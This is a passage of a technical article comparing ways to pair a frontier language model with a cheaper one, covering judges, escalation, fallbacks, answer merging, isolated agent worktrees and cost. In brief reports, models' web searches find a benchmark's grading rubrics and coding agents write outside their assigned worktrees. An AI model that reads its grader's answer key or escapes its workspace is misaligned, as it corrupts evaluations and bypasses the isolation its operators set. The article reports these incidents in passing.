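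A gain that large probably won't carry over to a frontier model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV with 16 other judges. On 350 difficult pairs of answers to reasoning, mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, JEV picked the better answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.9% for Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger models in Zhang and Shrestha's pairs. So JEV was probably a better judge than the models whose answers it was choosing between, which may explain some of its 4.1-point gain, but it would be a weaker judge than a frontier model.

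JEV's weaknesses are also fairly predictable. It nearly matched GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, such as whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It fell 7 to 28 points behind when the judge had to work something out, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It was also easier to fool with a wrong answer written in a more elaborate style.

### Escalating when the classifier is unsure

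Li and colleagues propose that the software accept JEV's verdict if its highest probability reaches a threshold and otherwise *escalate*, which means asking a stronger judge. On 1,610 pairs of answers, a threshold of 0.9 sent 31% of decisions to GPT-6. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, at 41% of the fee for using GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

JEV decides a much smaller share of hard pairs itself. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, the combination matched GPT-6's 90.2% exactly but escalated 74% of the pairs. The parallel arrangement would probably be more like this second test, because the agreement gate has already removed the easy tasks. GPT-6 also hadn't written any of the answers it judged in these tests, so the results don't reflect any bias a frontier model may have toward its own candidate.

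Developers have to set the threshold using their own tasks. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 of them and choosing the loosest threshold for which even a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss stays within two points. In their simulations, thresholds chosen using the measured loss exceeded that limit in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with about 5% for those chosen using the pessimistic estimate. One threshold they chose from a mixed sample reduced accuracy by 4.8 points on the difficult pairs, because only 32 of the 96 labelled examples were difficult pairs.

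A developer using two unequal models should also require more evidence before choosing the cheaper model's answer. A classifier whose input doesn't show which model wrote each answer starts, in effect, from even odds. But in the 90/80 example, when exactly one answer is right, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that it is the frontier model's. The developer should therefore choose the cheaper model's answer only when the classifier gives it a probability above 78%, rather than 50%. This threshold assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the tasks in question, which the developer can check on the labelled sample.

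Li and colleagues also ran 21 open-weight classifiers on the same judgments, and six were about as accurate as JEV. They didn't test these with escalation, but a company that can't send its data to another supplier could run one on its own hardware.

### When the decision fails

Every extra step can time out, run out of tokens or return something that the software can't read. Suppose that the judge in the 90/80 example, which gives a 1.0-point lift, fails on 2% of calls and the user then gets no answer. Without an agreement gate, these failures lose about 1.8 points, which makes the arrangement worse than the frontier model alone. If the software returns the frontier model's answer whenever the judge fails, the lift falls only from 1.0 to 0.98 points.

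That answer already exists and is the most accurate single answer available, so it should be the default, or *fallback*, for almost every failure.

| What went wrong | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The cheaper model's answer is late, empty or cut off | Return the frontier model's answer without adjudicating |
| The frontier model's call fails | Retry, then return the cheaper model's answer if it passes the available checks, and flag it |
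| Both candidates are missing | Report an error |
| A test crashes because of the test machine | Treat the test as not run |
| The classifier fails or returns invalid probabilities | Go on to the frontier model as judge |
| The judge times out or reaches its token limit | Return the frontier model's answer |
| The judge's choice is unreadable | Try one more way of reading it, then return the frontier model's answer |
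| The judge picks an empty candidate | Return the other one |
| The result is a tie | Return the frontier model's answer |

The software must save the frontier model's answer before adjudication begins. In one SELF-POT run, a model wrote a correct program and then used up its token allowance criticising it. The system discarded the program and submitted nothing.

Calls need a firm time limit because some never return. About 5% of the requests that Yang and colleagues sent to GLM-5 hung. Since the cheaper model can help on only a few per cent of tasks, the software shouldn't wait long for it once the frontier model has finished.

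A choice given in the wrong format can often still be read. SELF-POT asked its judges to end with a line naming the selected letter, but also accepted a single letter in a mathematical answer box and recorded that it had done so. A model can also reread replies that ordinary code can't interpret, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with multiple-choice replies in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026). The recovered answers were right about as often as the others, except for those from the smallest models, which were mostly wrong.

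Asking the judge for less text can prevent some of these failures. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* reports that when a judge reasoned step by step, nearly a fifth of its responses contained no readable verdict, and its agreement with human graders didn't improve. That judge was marking short factual answers. A harder decision may need step-by-step reasoning, in which case the judge needs a generous token limit and a fixed format for its last line.

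If the frontier model declines a request for safety reasons, the software should treat the refusal as an answer rather than a failed decision, and shouldn't replace it with the cheaper model's output.

The software should also log every fallback and its cause. Otherwise a judge that fails on every call will go unnoticed, because users will still receive the frontier model's answers. Meanwhile, the developer will be paying for a second model whose answers are never used.

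## Merging several answers into one on open-ended tasks

A report, a piece of advice or a research summary contains dozens of separate points rather than a single right answer, and each candidate usually gets some of the points right and misses others. One sample task in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research questions from the AI search company Perplexity, concerns industrial automation in Saudi Arabia. A full answer gives the size of the market, the government policies that drive demand, the contracts that Siemens and ABB have won, and three practical lessons for a sales representative. If only one candidate covers the contracts and only the other covers the policies, a judge that selects one answer loses either the contracts or the policies.

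The four cells used earlier for whole tasks can also classify the individual points in an answer. The headroom is then the share of points that only the cheaper model got right. Selecting the cheaper model's answer gains those points but loses the ones that only the frontier model got right. Merging can keep both in principle, but the merging model has to recognise which points are correct and keep the result short enough to read.

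This kind of work is also difficult to mark. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answers are long, can be valid in many forms and often depend on information that changes.

### The steps of merging

The documentation for OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a commercial merging service, describes a typical process. Between one and eight models answer the question in parallel. Each can search the web and open pages, with a default limit of eight steps of tool use. A judge model then reads all the answers and fills in five lists:

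- points on which all or most of the models agree
- contradictions between them
- points that only some of them covered
- insights that only one of them raised
- topics that none of them addressed

The model that received the user's request then writes a new answer, using these lists and the original answers. The judge can also search the web, so it can check a disputed figure. If the judge fails, that model writes from the original answers without the comparison.

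Mixture-of-Agents, the 2024 method from the first section, has no separate comparison step.

### OpenRouter's test on 100 research tasks

*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas, June 2026) reports OpenRouter's results on the DRACO tasks, which Perplexity adapted from real requests to its research service. Experts including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts worked on a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each task. The rubrics have an average of 39 criteria. About half check facts, and the rest cover depth, presentation and citations.

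A grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so an answer that earns 70 of 100 available points but has a fault worth −10 scores 60%. OpenRouter used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade each answer three times and averaged the results.

| Who answered | Who merged | Score |
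|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 43.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8, twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
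| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |

Opus scored 8.8 points higher when it merged its own answer with GPT-5.5's than when it worked alone. It gained 6.7 points by merging two of its own answers, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't need a second model. Using GPT-5.5 for the second answer added the other 2.1 points. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus alone, so that extra gain may not come entirely from the models being different.

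The three cheaper models averaged only 52.4% on their own. When Opus merged their answers, the result scored 5.9 points higher than Opus alone and within 0.8 points of what Opus scored by merging two of its own answers. But DeepSeek, the best of the three, beat Opus on its own, and the merged answer scored only 4.4 points higher than DeepSeek's.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together scored 3.7 points more than Fable alone. OpenRouter didn't report a test of Fable merged with itself, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from GPT-5.5. The table also doesn't include a frontier model paired with a single much cheaper one. Opus with GPT-5.5 is the closest case, but GPT-5.5 cost only 16% less per task than Opus 4.7 in the code review test described earlier.

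Some of the gain from merging Opus with itself may come from more research. Thomas suggests that Opus would have scored higher with a larger allowance of tool calls. Two Opus answers use two allowances, and according to OpenRouter's documentation, the judge gets its own. A single Opus run with three times the usual allowance would show how much of the 6.7-point gain depends on merging.

### How far to trust the scores

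OpenRouter sells the service it tested, and the model that graded the answers may have scored the merged ones higher for their polish, a bias covered in the section on judging errors. The size of the gaps also depends on the grader. *DRACO* reports scores from three graders for the same systems. Perplexity's research service running on Opus 4.5 beat plain Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro as grader, 0.6 with GPT-5.2 and 0.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 6.7-point gain measured with one grader could therefore be much smaller with another.

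The rubrics also suit merged answers. An average DRACO task has 20.1 factual criteria that reward a correct statement and only 0.4 that penalise a wrong one, which weakens Thomas's argument that the negative criteria stop a model from raising its score by writing more. Each extra correct claim may earn points, while an extra false claim usually loses no points unless the rubric's writers anticipated it. A merged answer that includes nearly everything should therefore score well, even if a careful reader would trust it less.

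In early runs, the models' web searches found the rubrics. OpenRouter then blocked the sites that hosted them, and all the published June results come from runs made after the block.

Fable's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks, so both Fable scores cover only the other 93. This matters most for OpenRouter's claim that the three cheaper models came within 1% of Fable at half the cost. If the cheaper models' merged answers scored 10 points lower on those seven tasks than on the other 93, their score on the 93 would be 65.4%, level with Fable's.

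OpenRouter's figures also changed a lot in two weeks. At the end of May, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.3% for Kimi K2.6, about 20 and 26 points below their June scores. GPT-5.5's score barely changed. The three cheaper models' merged score rose by only 0.9 points, even though Opus 4.8 had replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the merging model. As a result, the merged score's lead over the best of the three models alone fell from 21.8 points to 4.4. The June models seem to have had one more tool, which might explain part of the change. Such large swings are a good reason not to rely on the exact size of any gain over a cheap model.

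The May test also showed that a third model doesn't always help. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5% alone, to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the overall score from 66.0% to 65.9%. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic questions and 1.6 on product comparisons, but fell by 2.7 on general knowledge and 1.6 on finding obscure facts. With only 6 to 20 tasks in each subject, these changes could easily be due to chance. In June, adding the same model to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised the score by 0.7 points.

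### Attempts to repeat the result

TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (2026) reports 70.6% on DRACO for a group of frontier models whose answers Opus merged, 1.6 points above OpenRouter's best score. But TrustedRouter competes with OpenRouter, and it compared its own run with OpenRouter's published figures. It also set the grader to high reasoning effort, while OpenRouter's May test used low effort.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. They gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, without search or other tools. Grok 4.6 organised the three answers into notes on claims, conflicts, calculations and sources, then wrote the final answer from the notes alone in a separate call. DeepSeek Flash graded each criterion from 0 to 4, so the scores aren't comparable with OpenRouter's.

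The merged answers averaged 71.0 points, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5 alone, the best single model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 points in Opus's favour to 1.6 in the merged answers' favour, so the four extra model calls brought no clear improvement. The merged answers beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 87 of the 100 tasks and Gemini on 86. A simpler version, which merged the three answers in one call, averaged 69.1, below Opus alone.

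Wu and colleagues may have found so much less benefit from merging than OpenRouter did for several reasons. Their models had no search, so they couldn't bring back different sources, and an extra call couldn't do more research. Opus 5's partners were also weaker, scoring 5.7 and 7.9 points below it, whereas GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Opus 4.8 in OpenRouter's test. The two tests also used different models to merge the answers.

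OpenRouter's table has no margins of error, but theirs can help in reading it. On these 100 tasks, their intervals extended 1.1 to 1.6 points on either side of the measured difference. If OpenRouter's margins were similar, its gaps of 0.7 and 0.8 points would be indistinguishable from chance, the 2.1 points from using GPT-5.5 would be only just outside the margin, and the 6.7 points from merging Opus with itself would be well outside it.

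### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Earlier studies of Mixture-of-Agents reached different answers to the same question. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* repeated the original test with the same six open models and the same merging model. A GPT-4-based grader compared each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score was the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length. WizardLM, the best of the six, scored 53.1 alone. Merging one answer from each model scored 59.1, and merging six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7. Mixing models therefore gained 6.0 points over WizardLM alone, less than half the 12.6 points gained by merging WizardLM's own answers.

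The paper then tried 13 mixtures of three small specialist models on questions with definite answers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct merged the answers in every case below.

| Task | Best model alone | Best of 13 mixtures | Best model's own answers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Predicting what code does | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

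On code and mathematics, even the best mixture was less accurate than the specialist alone. In more than 200 further experiments, answer quality and variety both helped, but the best results usually came from high quality and fairly low variety. A cheaper model that lowers the average quality therefore has to contribute a lot that the other answers lack.

The two top-ranked models on the GPT-4-graded test gained only 1.8 and 2.6 points when each merged four of its own answers. Neither model had search tools, so these smaller gains are consistent with much of Opus's 6.7-point gain coming from extra research.

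Later tests disagree about whether mixing models works better than repeating the best one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. A team of five similarly accurate models did better than the average of five single-model teams, but no better than the team that repeated the best model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups beat the best single model on formal logic problems, even when that model ran the same number of times with varied prompts. Those groups voted or debated, so the result may not apply to writing a report.

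The choice of merging model can matter more than the choice of partner. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), changing only the merging model moved the score from 78.3% to 91.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at merging. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst, even though it was strong when it answered alone, so a developer shouldn't assume that a frontier model that writes good answers will also merge them well.

Merging may also be the wrong choice for some open-ended work. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared merging with selection on 42 tasks in seven categories. The judges did not prefer the merged answer to a single Claude Opus answer on any of the 42 tasks. When a judge picked one answer from a mixed group, the result had an 81% win rate against Opus. That rate was inflated because the selection and the scoring were not fully separate. With fully independent judges,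 the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, although selection still came out ahead.

These results seem to contradict OpenRouter's, probably in part because the two were scored differently. A rubric gives credit for every extra correct point, while a judge comparing two whole texts may prefer the one with a clear line of argument. Merging therefore looks better suited to research that has to cover many facts than to an essay or a strategy memo.

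Maryanskyy and colleagues also found that adding Claude Haiku, a much weaker model, to the mixed group raised the group's win rate and lowered the cost. They hadn't planned this comparison, and it involved selecting one answer rather than merging several, so it is only weak evidence that a cheap model can help on open-ended tasks.

### Points that merging loses

In *LLM councils show groupthink* (Krishnan, 2026), three models answered eight strategy questions and eight writing prompts, and a fourth merged their answers. A Claude Sonnet model split every answer into separate ideas, and two judges rated the ideas without being told where they came from. The merged answers kept just 22% of the highly rated ideas that only one of the three models had raised. One lost idea, from a plan to recover damaged customer data, was to ask users to confirm their details the next time they logged in.

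Selecting one whole answer kept 37% of these ideas. Choosing one of three answers at random would keep about a third on average, so merging preserved fewer of them than a random choice would.

Having the models review one another's answers first made little difference. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this design in an open-source program, which Language Log's *LLM Council* describes. Each model answers the prompt, the models review and rank one another's answers, and a "chairman" model writes the final response. In Krishnan's test, this version kept 24% of the good ideas that only one model had raised and about a third of those that several had raised.

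Wu and colleagues found smaller losses in factual research. Their two-step merge met 51.1% of the positive criteria that exactly one candidate had met, and their one-call merge met 43.7%. Some of this loss may be marking noise, because a criterion that only one answer meets is often borderline. The two-step merge's advantage is also doubtful, because the one-call merge scored 1.7 points higher overall on the 68 tasks where the providers returned matching model labels.

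Losses like these matter even more with two candidates, because every point is either in both answers or in only one. The points that only the cheaper model found are the whole reason for running it, and merging might drop half of them or more. Merging can also drop points that only the frontier model found, which the user would have received without it. It is probably safer to start from the frontier model's answer, let the merging step add or correct points, and require it to give a reason for each deletion.

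### Errors that merging carries over

A merged answer can repeat a false claim that both candidates made, especially because OpenRouter's judge treats agreement as a sign of higher confidence. An error in only one candidate can also end up in the merged answer. If the cheaper model invents a contract value and the frontier model gives none, the two answers don't contradict each other, and the comparison lists the invented figure as a unique insight.

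Correct facts can become wrong when merging separates them from their context. Wu and colleagues point out that a market estimate may cover a broader industry, or its source may describe an earlier year. If one candidate gives sales for 2023 and another gives growth for 2025, merging them can produce a forecast that neither source supports. The comparison should therefore record the date, scope and source of each figure, and the judge should look up any important claim that only one candidate made.

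Saving the comparison makes these mistakes easier to trace. In Wu and colleagues' design, Grok writes the answer from the notes alone, so a reviewer can tell whether a missing point was left out of the notes or dropped from the answer. But Grok can't go back to the candidates for anything the notes left out.

Having one model read everything works better than letting several models discuss their findings. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents all had evidence for the wrong decision, but only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, although Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. A merging model is in a similar position to that single agent if each candidate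 has written down its decisive facts.

### Merging in other products

vLLM's Semantic Router, software that directs requests to different models, includes its own version of Fusion. The operator writes rules that reserve merging for certain requests, such as hard research questions, and send simple ones to a single model. If one of the answering models fails, the software can either continue without it or stop, depending on the settings. It can also return a record of which models took part, what each wrote and how many tokens the whole process used.

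OpenRouter's scores are weak evidence of how well vLLM's version works. In applications that use tools, vLLM lets only the final model call them, so the candidate models can't do their own searches as they did in OpenRouter's test. vLLM cites OpenRouter's results and has not yet published its own quality comparison.

LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that merging completed 14 of 21 command-line tasks, while a single model completed 9. LiteLLM ran each version only once and treats the result as a reason for developers to test merging on their own work. It recommends merging for jobs that can run unattended, because the wait is too long for someone expecting an immediate reply.

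## Running the arrangement on agents that take actions

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step until it decides the task is finished. A tool might edit a file, run a command, send an email or issue a refund. If a shop gives the same refund request to two agents and both carry it out, the customer gets two refunds, and picking the better run afterwards doesn't reverse the other payment.

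Agents that share a workspace also interfere with each other. If both edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's change or build on it, so the two runs are no longer independent candidates. The usual fallback, returning the frontier model's saved answer, may not work because the files or accounts it relied on may have changed.

Three forms of the arrangement avoid these problems.

| Form | What changes the real environment | What the judge should read |
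|---|---|---|
| Each agent works in its own copy | Only the chosen run's changes, applied afterwards | The final changes and test results, plus the logs if these leave doubt |
| The models write plans and one agent acts | One run, following the chosen plan | Both plans and the facts they rely on |
| A second model advises during one run | One run | The goal, the log so far and the current state |

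A run's final state matters more than how the run ended. In the SELF-POT benchmark, Yang and colleagues found six agent runs that hit a resource limit but still completed the task correctly.

### Giving each agent its own copy

The usual way to separate agents working on code is to give each one a Git *worktree*, an extra working folder attached to the same project. Two agents can then edit the same file without changing each other's version. Anthropic recommends worktrees in its Claude Code documentation when agents' tasks involve the same files. Its "agent teams" feature doesn't separate agents this way, so each agent has to work on different files. Agent teams are therefore unsuitable here, because both candidates have to attempt the same change.

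Software Mansion's *going 10x* explains that a worktree contains only the files Git tracks, so installed packages, generated files and private settings may be missing. The *Worktrees* documentation for the coding tool Cursor includes sample setup scripts that install packages, copy the settings file and update the database structure.

Copying the settings file can undo the separation. If both agents get the same database address, one agent can delete records that the other's tests need. Each agent therefore needs its own database, and test accounts for any outside services.

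*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes building this separation into the operating system. Each agent gets its own group of processes and a private layer of file changes on top of a frozen original. The system keeps the changes from the first agent to commit and discards the rest. A setup with a judge would have to block commits until the judge has chosen, or the system would simply keep the faster agent's changes.

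Discarding a run's copy of the files does not undo the emails it sent. The software can instead hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue and release only those from the chosen run. This works if sending is the last step, but not if the agent needs a reply to continue, as when it negotiates a delivery date with a supplier. Only one model can carry out a task like that, so the other can contribute only a plan or advice.

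### Choosing between finished patches

Most of the evidence on separate copies comes from coding agents, whose output is a *patch*, a set of edits to a project. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected patches that six agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and compared ways of choosing one patch per issue. The table shows results for four of the agents, with the model Minimax-m2.7 judging the patches or writing the tests.

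| How the system chose | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Always use the patch from one agent, Livesweagent | 79.2% |
| Model judge that doesn't run the code | 79.0% |
| Patch that passes the most generated tests | 80.8% |
| TestGRAD | 84.2% |
| Perfect choice | 87.0% |

TestGRAD looks for a test that some patches pass and others fail. If it finds none, a model revises the project's tests and tries again, up to eight times. A separate checker then uses the differing results to choose a patch.

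Counting passed tests worked less well because a wrong patch can pass many weak tests and a correct one can fail an outdated test. Test quality made a large difference. Without the repeated revisions, TestGRAD solved only 75.0%, less than Livesweagent alone.

The gain was much smaller with two agents. TestGRAD solved 81.2% when choosing between Livesweagent and a second agent, Sonar. He and colleagues call Livesweagent the best single agent, but they also report that choosing at random between the two would solve 79.8%, which implies that Sonar alone solved 80.4%. On 30 issues, exactly one of the two agents succeeded. TestGRAD chose the correct patch on 22 of them. Always choosing Sonar's patch would have been right on 18, so TestGRAD's gain over the better agent was four issues out of 500.

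A checklist can be better evidence than tests written by a model. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had an agent explore each project and write a checklist for judging 16 patches from the same model. The checklists led to a working patch on 40.6% of issues in one set of patches and 54.2% in another, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% for agent-written tests. A developer whose project has few reliable tests could give the judge a similar checklist, written before the judge sees either patch.

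Logs can help too. In *FunDM* (2026), a judge with about 8 billion parameters read the task and the recent part of each run's log, then estimated whether the changes would pass hidden tests. Each task had up to eight runs, at least one of them successful. The judge chose a successful run on 74 of 100 tasks, compared with about 55 for a random choice. Beating a random choice is easier than beating a rule that always keeps the frontier model's run, so this result shows only that the logs contain useful information.

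*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) runs the tests saved from each attempt against the patches from the others, without a judge. It uses only test sets that check both that the fix works and that existing features still work. With two candidates, this means testing the frontier model's patch with the cheaper model's tests, and vice versa. An agent's tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the issue as its patch, so passing the other agent's tests is better evidence that a patch is correct than passing tests from the agent that wrote it.

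The patches in the TestGRAD study date from 2025, and current agents leave less room for improvement. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), so a second agent could add at most about 2 to 4 points to either. The 51 hardest tasks leave more room, since Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of them.

The software that runs a model's tools, called its *scaffold*, also affects the score. A third model, Inkling, scored from 84.1% to 91.6% across three scaffolds. A fair test of a second agent should therefore run each model in the scaffold that suits it best. Otherwise, an apparent gain from the second model may only make up for a poor scaffold.

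### Tools that compare agents for the developer

Some coding tools already do part of this. Cursor version 2.2 added a judge that waits for all the agents to finish, recommends one result and explains why. A Cursor employee said the judge analyses each solution's logic and explores the code to check it, but doesn't optimise for style, code size or cost.

In version 3, Cursor introduced a command that gives several models the same task, each in its own worktree. A parent agent comments on the results, and the user can choose one or ask the agent to merge parts of several. AI Engineer (2026) notes that users can preview competing web page designs before they choose. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the tool is now called Grok Build. Neither announcement includes a figure for how often the recommended result was correct.

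Several early users of Cursor's version 3 complained that agents edited the main folder instead of their own worktree. That version relied on agents to follow written instructions for creating a separate copy and staying inside it. Cursor may have fixed the problem since, but the complaints show why the software should create each copy and block writes outside it.

Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes a more automatic tool. For tasks marked complex or ambiguous, it scores each result using tests, code-style checks, the size of the change and a model judge, then merges the winner and deletes the other worktrees. This saves the developer time, but a wrong choice goes straight into the project. I'd want to see the judge's record on past tasks before letting the tool merge automatically.

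### Comparing plans before anyone acts

If the environment can't be copied, the models can write competing plans for the judge to choose from. SELF-POT tested a version of this in which one model wrote two or four plans, picked one and carried it out. The test used 160 workflow tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and the table shows how many tasks each model completed.

| Model | Ordinary run | Choice of two plans | Choice of four plans |
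|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78 | 82 | 81 |
| GLM-5 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On average, choosing between plans lowered the success rate by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. Most of that drop came from MiniMax and GPT-OSS, whose runs usually failed before carrying out any plan. MiniMax failed at the planning or choosing step on 159 of 160 tasks in each version, and GPT-OSS failed there on 117 tasks with two plans and 111 with four. They often produced no final plan, or called a tool when the software required a plan or a choice.

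These failures are weak evidence about the quality of the plans. When planning fails, nothing in the environment has changed yet, so the software can simply start an ordinary run by the frontier model. SELF-POT instead ended the run when the choice was invalid. GLM-5's results also fell by half, so formatting problems may not explain the whole loss.

On 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, choosing between plans did not change the average score of the three models tested. Flash completed three tasks with or without it, though not always the same three, and the other two models completed none. These scores are too low to show much about the method.

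SELF-POT didn't test plans from two different models or use a frontier model to choose between them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 of the 160 workflows in ordinary runs, so a second model's plan could have prevented at most 12 failures. The models wrote their plans before using any tools, so they had to guess what they would find. It would probably be better to let the frontier model look around first without changing anything, then give both planners what it found.

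*CodeTaste* (2026) found a larger benefit on code restructuring. GPT-5.2 averaged 16.4% with a single plan and 25.5% when a judge chose from five. Sonnet 4.5 scored lower with five plans than with one. *CodeTaste* calls its judge an "oracle", which suggests that the judge had information about the right result that would be unavailable in real use, so GPT-5.2's gain is probably an upper limit.

### Getting advice during a single run

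A second model can also advise an agent while it works. SELF-POT tested a model advising itself. After every two turns, the model reviewed its progress and suggested whether to continue, repair something, make a new plan or stop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of the 160 workflows with this advice, down from 78 without it. It completed 11 workflows that it had failed without the advice, but failed 34 that it had completed, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

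A different model might give better advice, but frequent interruptions carry a risk. It seems safer to ask for advice only at certain points, such as after a failed test or before a payment. The frontier model should make the final decision, and the software should carry out each action only once.

LiteLLM's merging test, mentioned in the previous section, used a more intensive version. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed work, and Fable merged the proposals on 167 of 169 turns. The models therefore shared one run, and LiteLLM never compared three finished runs.

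The merged version completed 14 Terminal-Bench tasks and Fable alone completed 9. Eight of those tasks were the same. The merged version also completed six that Fable alone did not, and Fable alone completed one on which the merged version ran out of time.

Total spending rose from $67.13 to $91.64.

| Model in the merged version | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $70.37 | 77% |
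| Claude Opus 5 | $17.37 | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | $3.90 | 4% |

The merged version took fewer than half of the 395 turns Fable needed alone. But Fable's share of the merged version's cost was still higher than the total cost of running Fable alone, because on almost every turn it both wrote a proposal and merged all three. Merging less often could save much more than removing Kimi, which would save very little.

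With only 21 tasks and one run of each version, the result could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen about one time in eight. LiteLLM also has a commercial interest in the result.

Even a larger test with this design couldn't show that the other models caused the gain, because LiteLLM didn't test Fable merging three of its own proposals. In OpenRouter's research test, merging a model's own outputs produced most of the gain, and the same could be true here.

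### Reviewing the finished change

In a simpler variant, one agent does the work and another model reviews the change before it takes effect. The closest evidence is Xiang and colleagues' code review test, covered earlier. After review by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5's programs scored slightly lower than programs Opus wrote itself.

Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failed programs and broke 5 of the 83 that worked. One of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Opus tended to repair one part of a program, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to start again, but they didn't count how often each did this.

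A reviewer that can run tests in its own copy of the project would probably catch more errors than Opus did by reading alone, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. But reviewing a change to a large project is harder than reviewing a single-file contest program, because an edit that looks correct in one file can break another. If an agent sends messages or makes payments, the reviewer has to check them before they go out, while the software can still cancel them.

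## Working out the cost and the delay

The parallel arrangement adds two items to the price of a frontier answer, the cheaper model's answer and, on some tasks, the adjudication.

cost per task = frontier call + cheaper call + (share adjudicated × adjudication call)

If the frontier model answers every task, the total includes its full price plus any charges for the cheaper model and for adjudication. The arrangement can improve reliability, but it can't cost less than running the frontier model alone.

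### What the two answers cost

Yang and colleagues recorded the average cost of a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 and by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on each of their four kinds of task.

| Task | Opus 5.5 | V4.1 Flash | Flash's cost as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 10.3 cents | 5.1 cents | 50% |
| Contest programming | 2.8 cents | 1.3 cents | 46% |
| App workflows | 9.7 cents | 2.0 cents | 21% |
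| Command-line tasks | $1.93 | 30.7 cents | 16% |

Opus's output price is about 17 times Flash's ($20 against $1.20 per million tokens), but Opus cost only twice as much on mathematics because Flash generated far more tokens. The problems are short, so output must account for nearly all of the cost, which implies about 42,000 output tokens per problem for Flash and 5,000 for Opus.

Suppose that adjudicating one of these mathematics problems costs 8 cents, enough for Opus to read 3,000 tokens and write 3,400. If every problem is adjudicated, the total cost per problem is 23.4 cents. If an agreement gate sends only a quarter of problems to adjudication, the average total cost per problem is 17.4 cents, still 69% more than Opus alone.

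The 8 cents is an assumption, but figures from the same study give some idea of what a judge costs. Three mathematics answers from Flash cost 14.4 cents without a judge and 17.6 cents when Flash also judged them, so the judge call cost about two thirds as much as an answer. At that ratio, a judge call to Opus would cost about 7 cents. In programming, where the judge could also run the example tests, judging cost nearly as much as three attempts, so it is better to take the cost of adjudication from logs of the actual task.

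Merging the answers costs more than choosing one because the model has to write a full new answer. OpenRouter tells customers to expect its merging service, with the default three models, to cost roughly four to five times as much as a single answer. That price covers the three answers, the comparison and the final text.

### When the frontier model only judges

If cheaper models write all the candidates, the frontier answer drops out of the sum.

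cost per task = cheaper calls + (share adjudicated × adjudication call)

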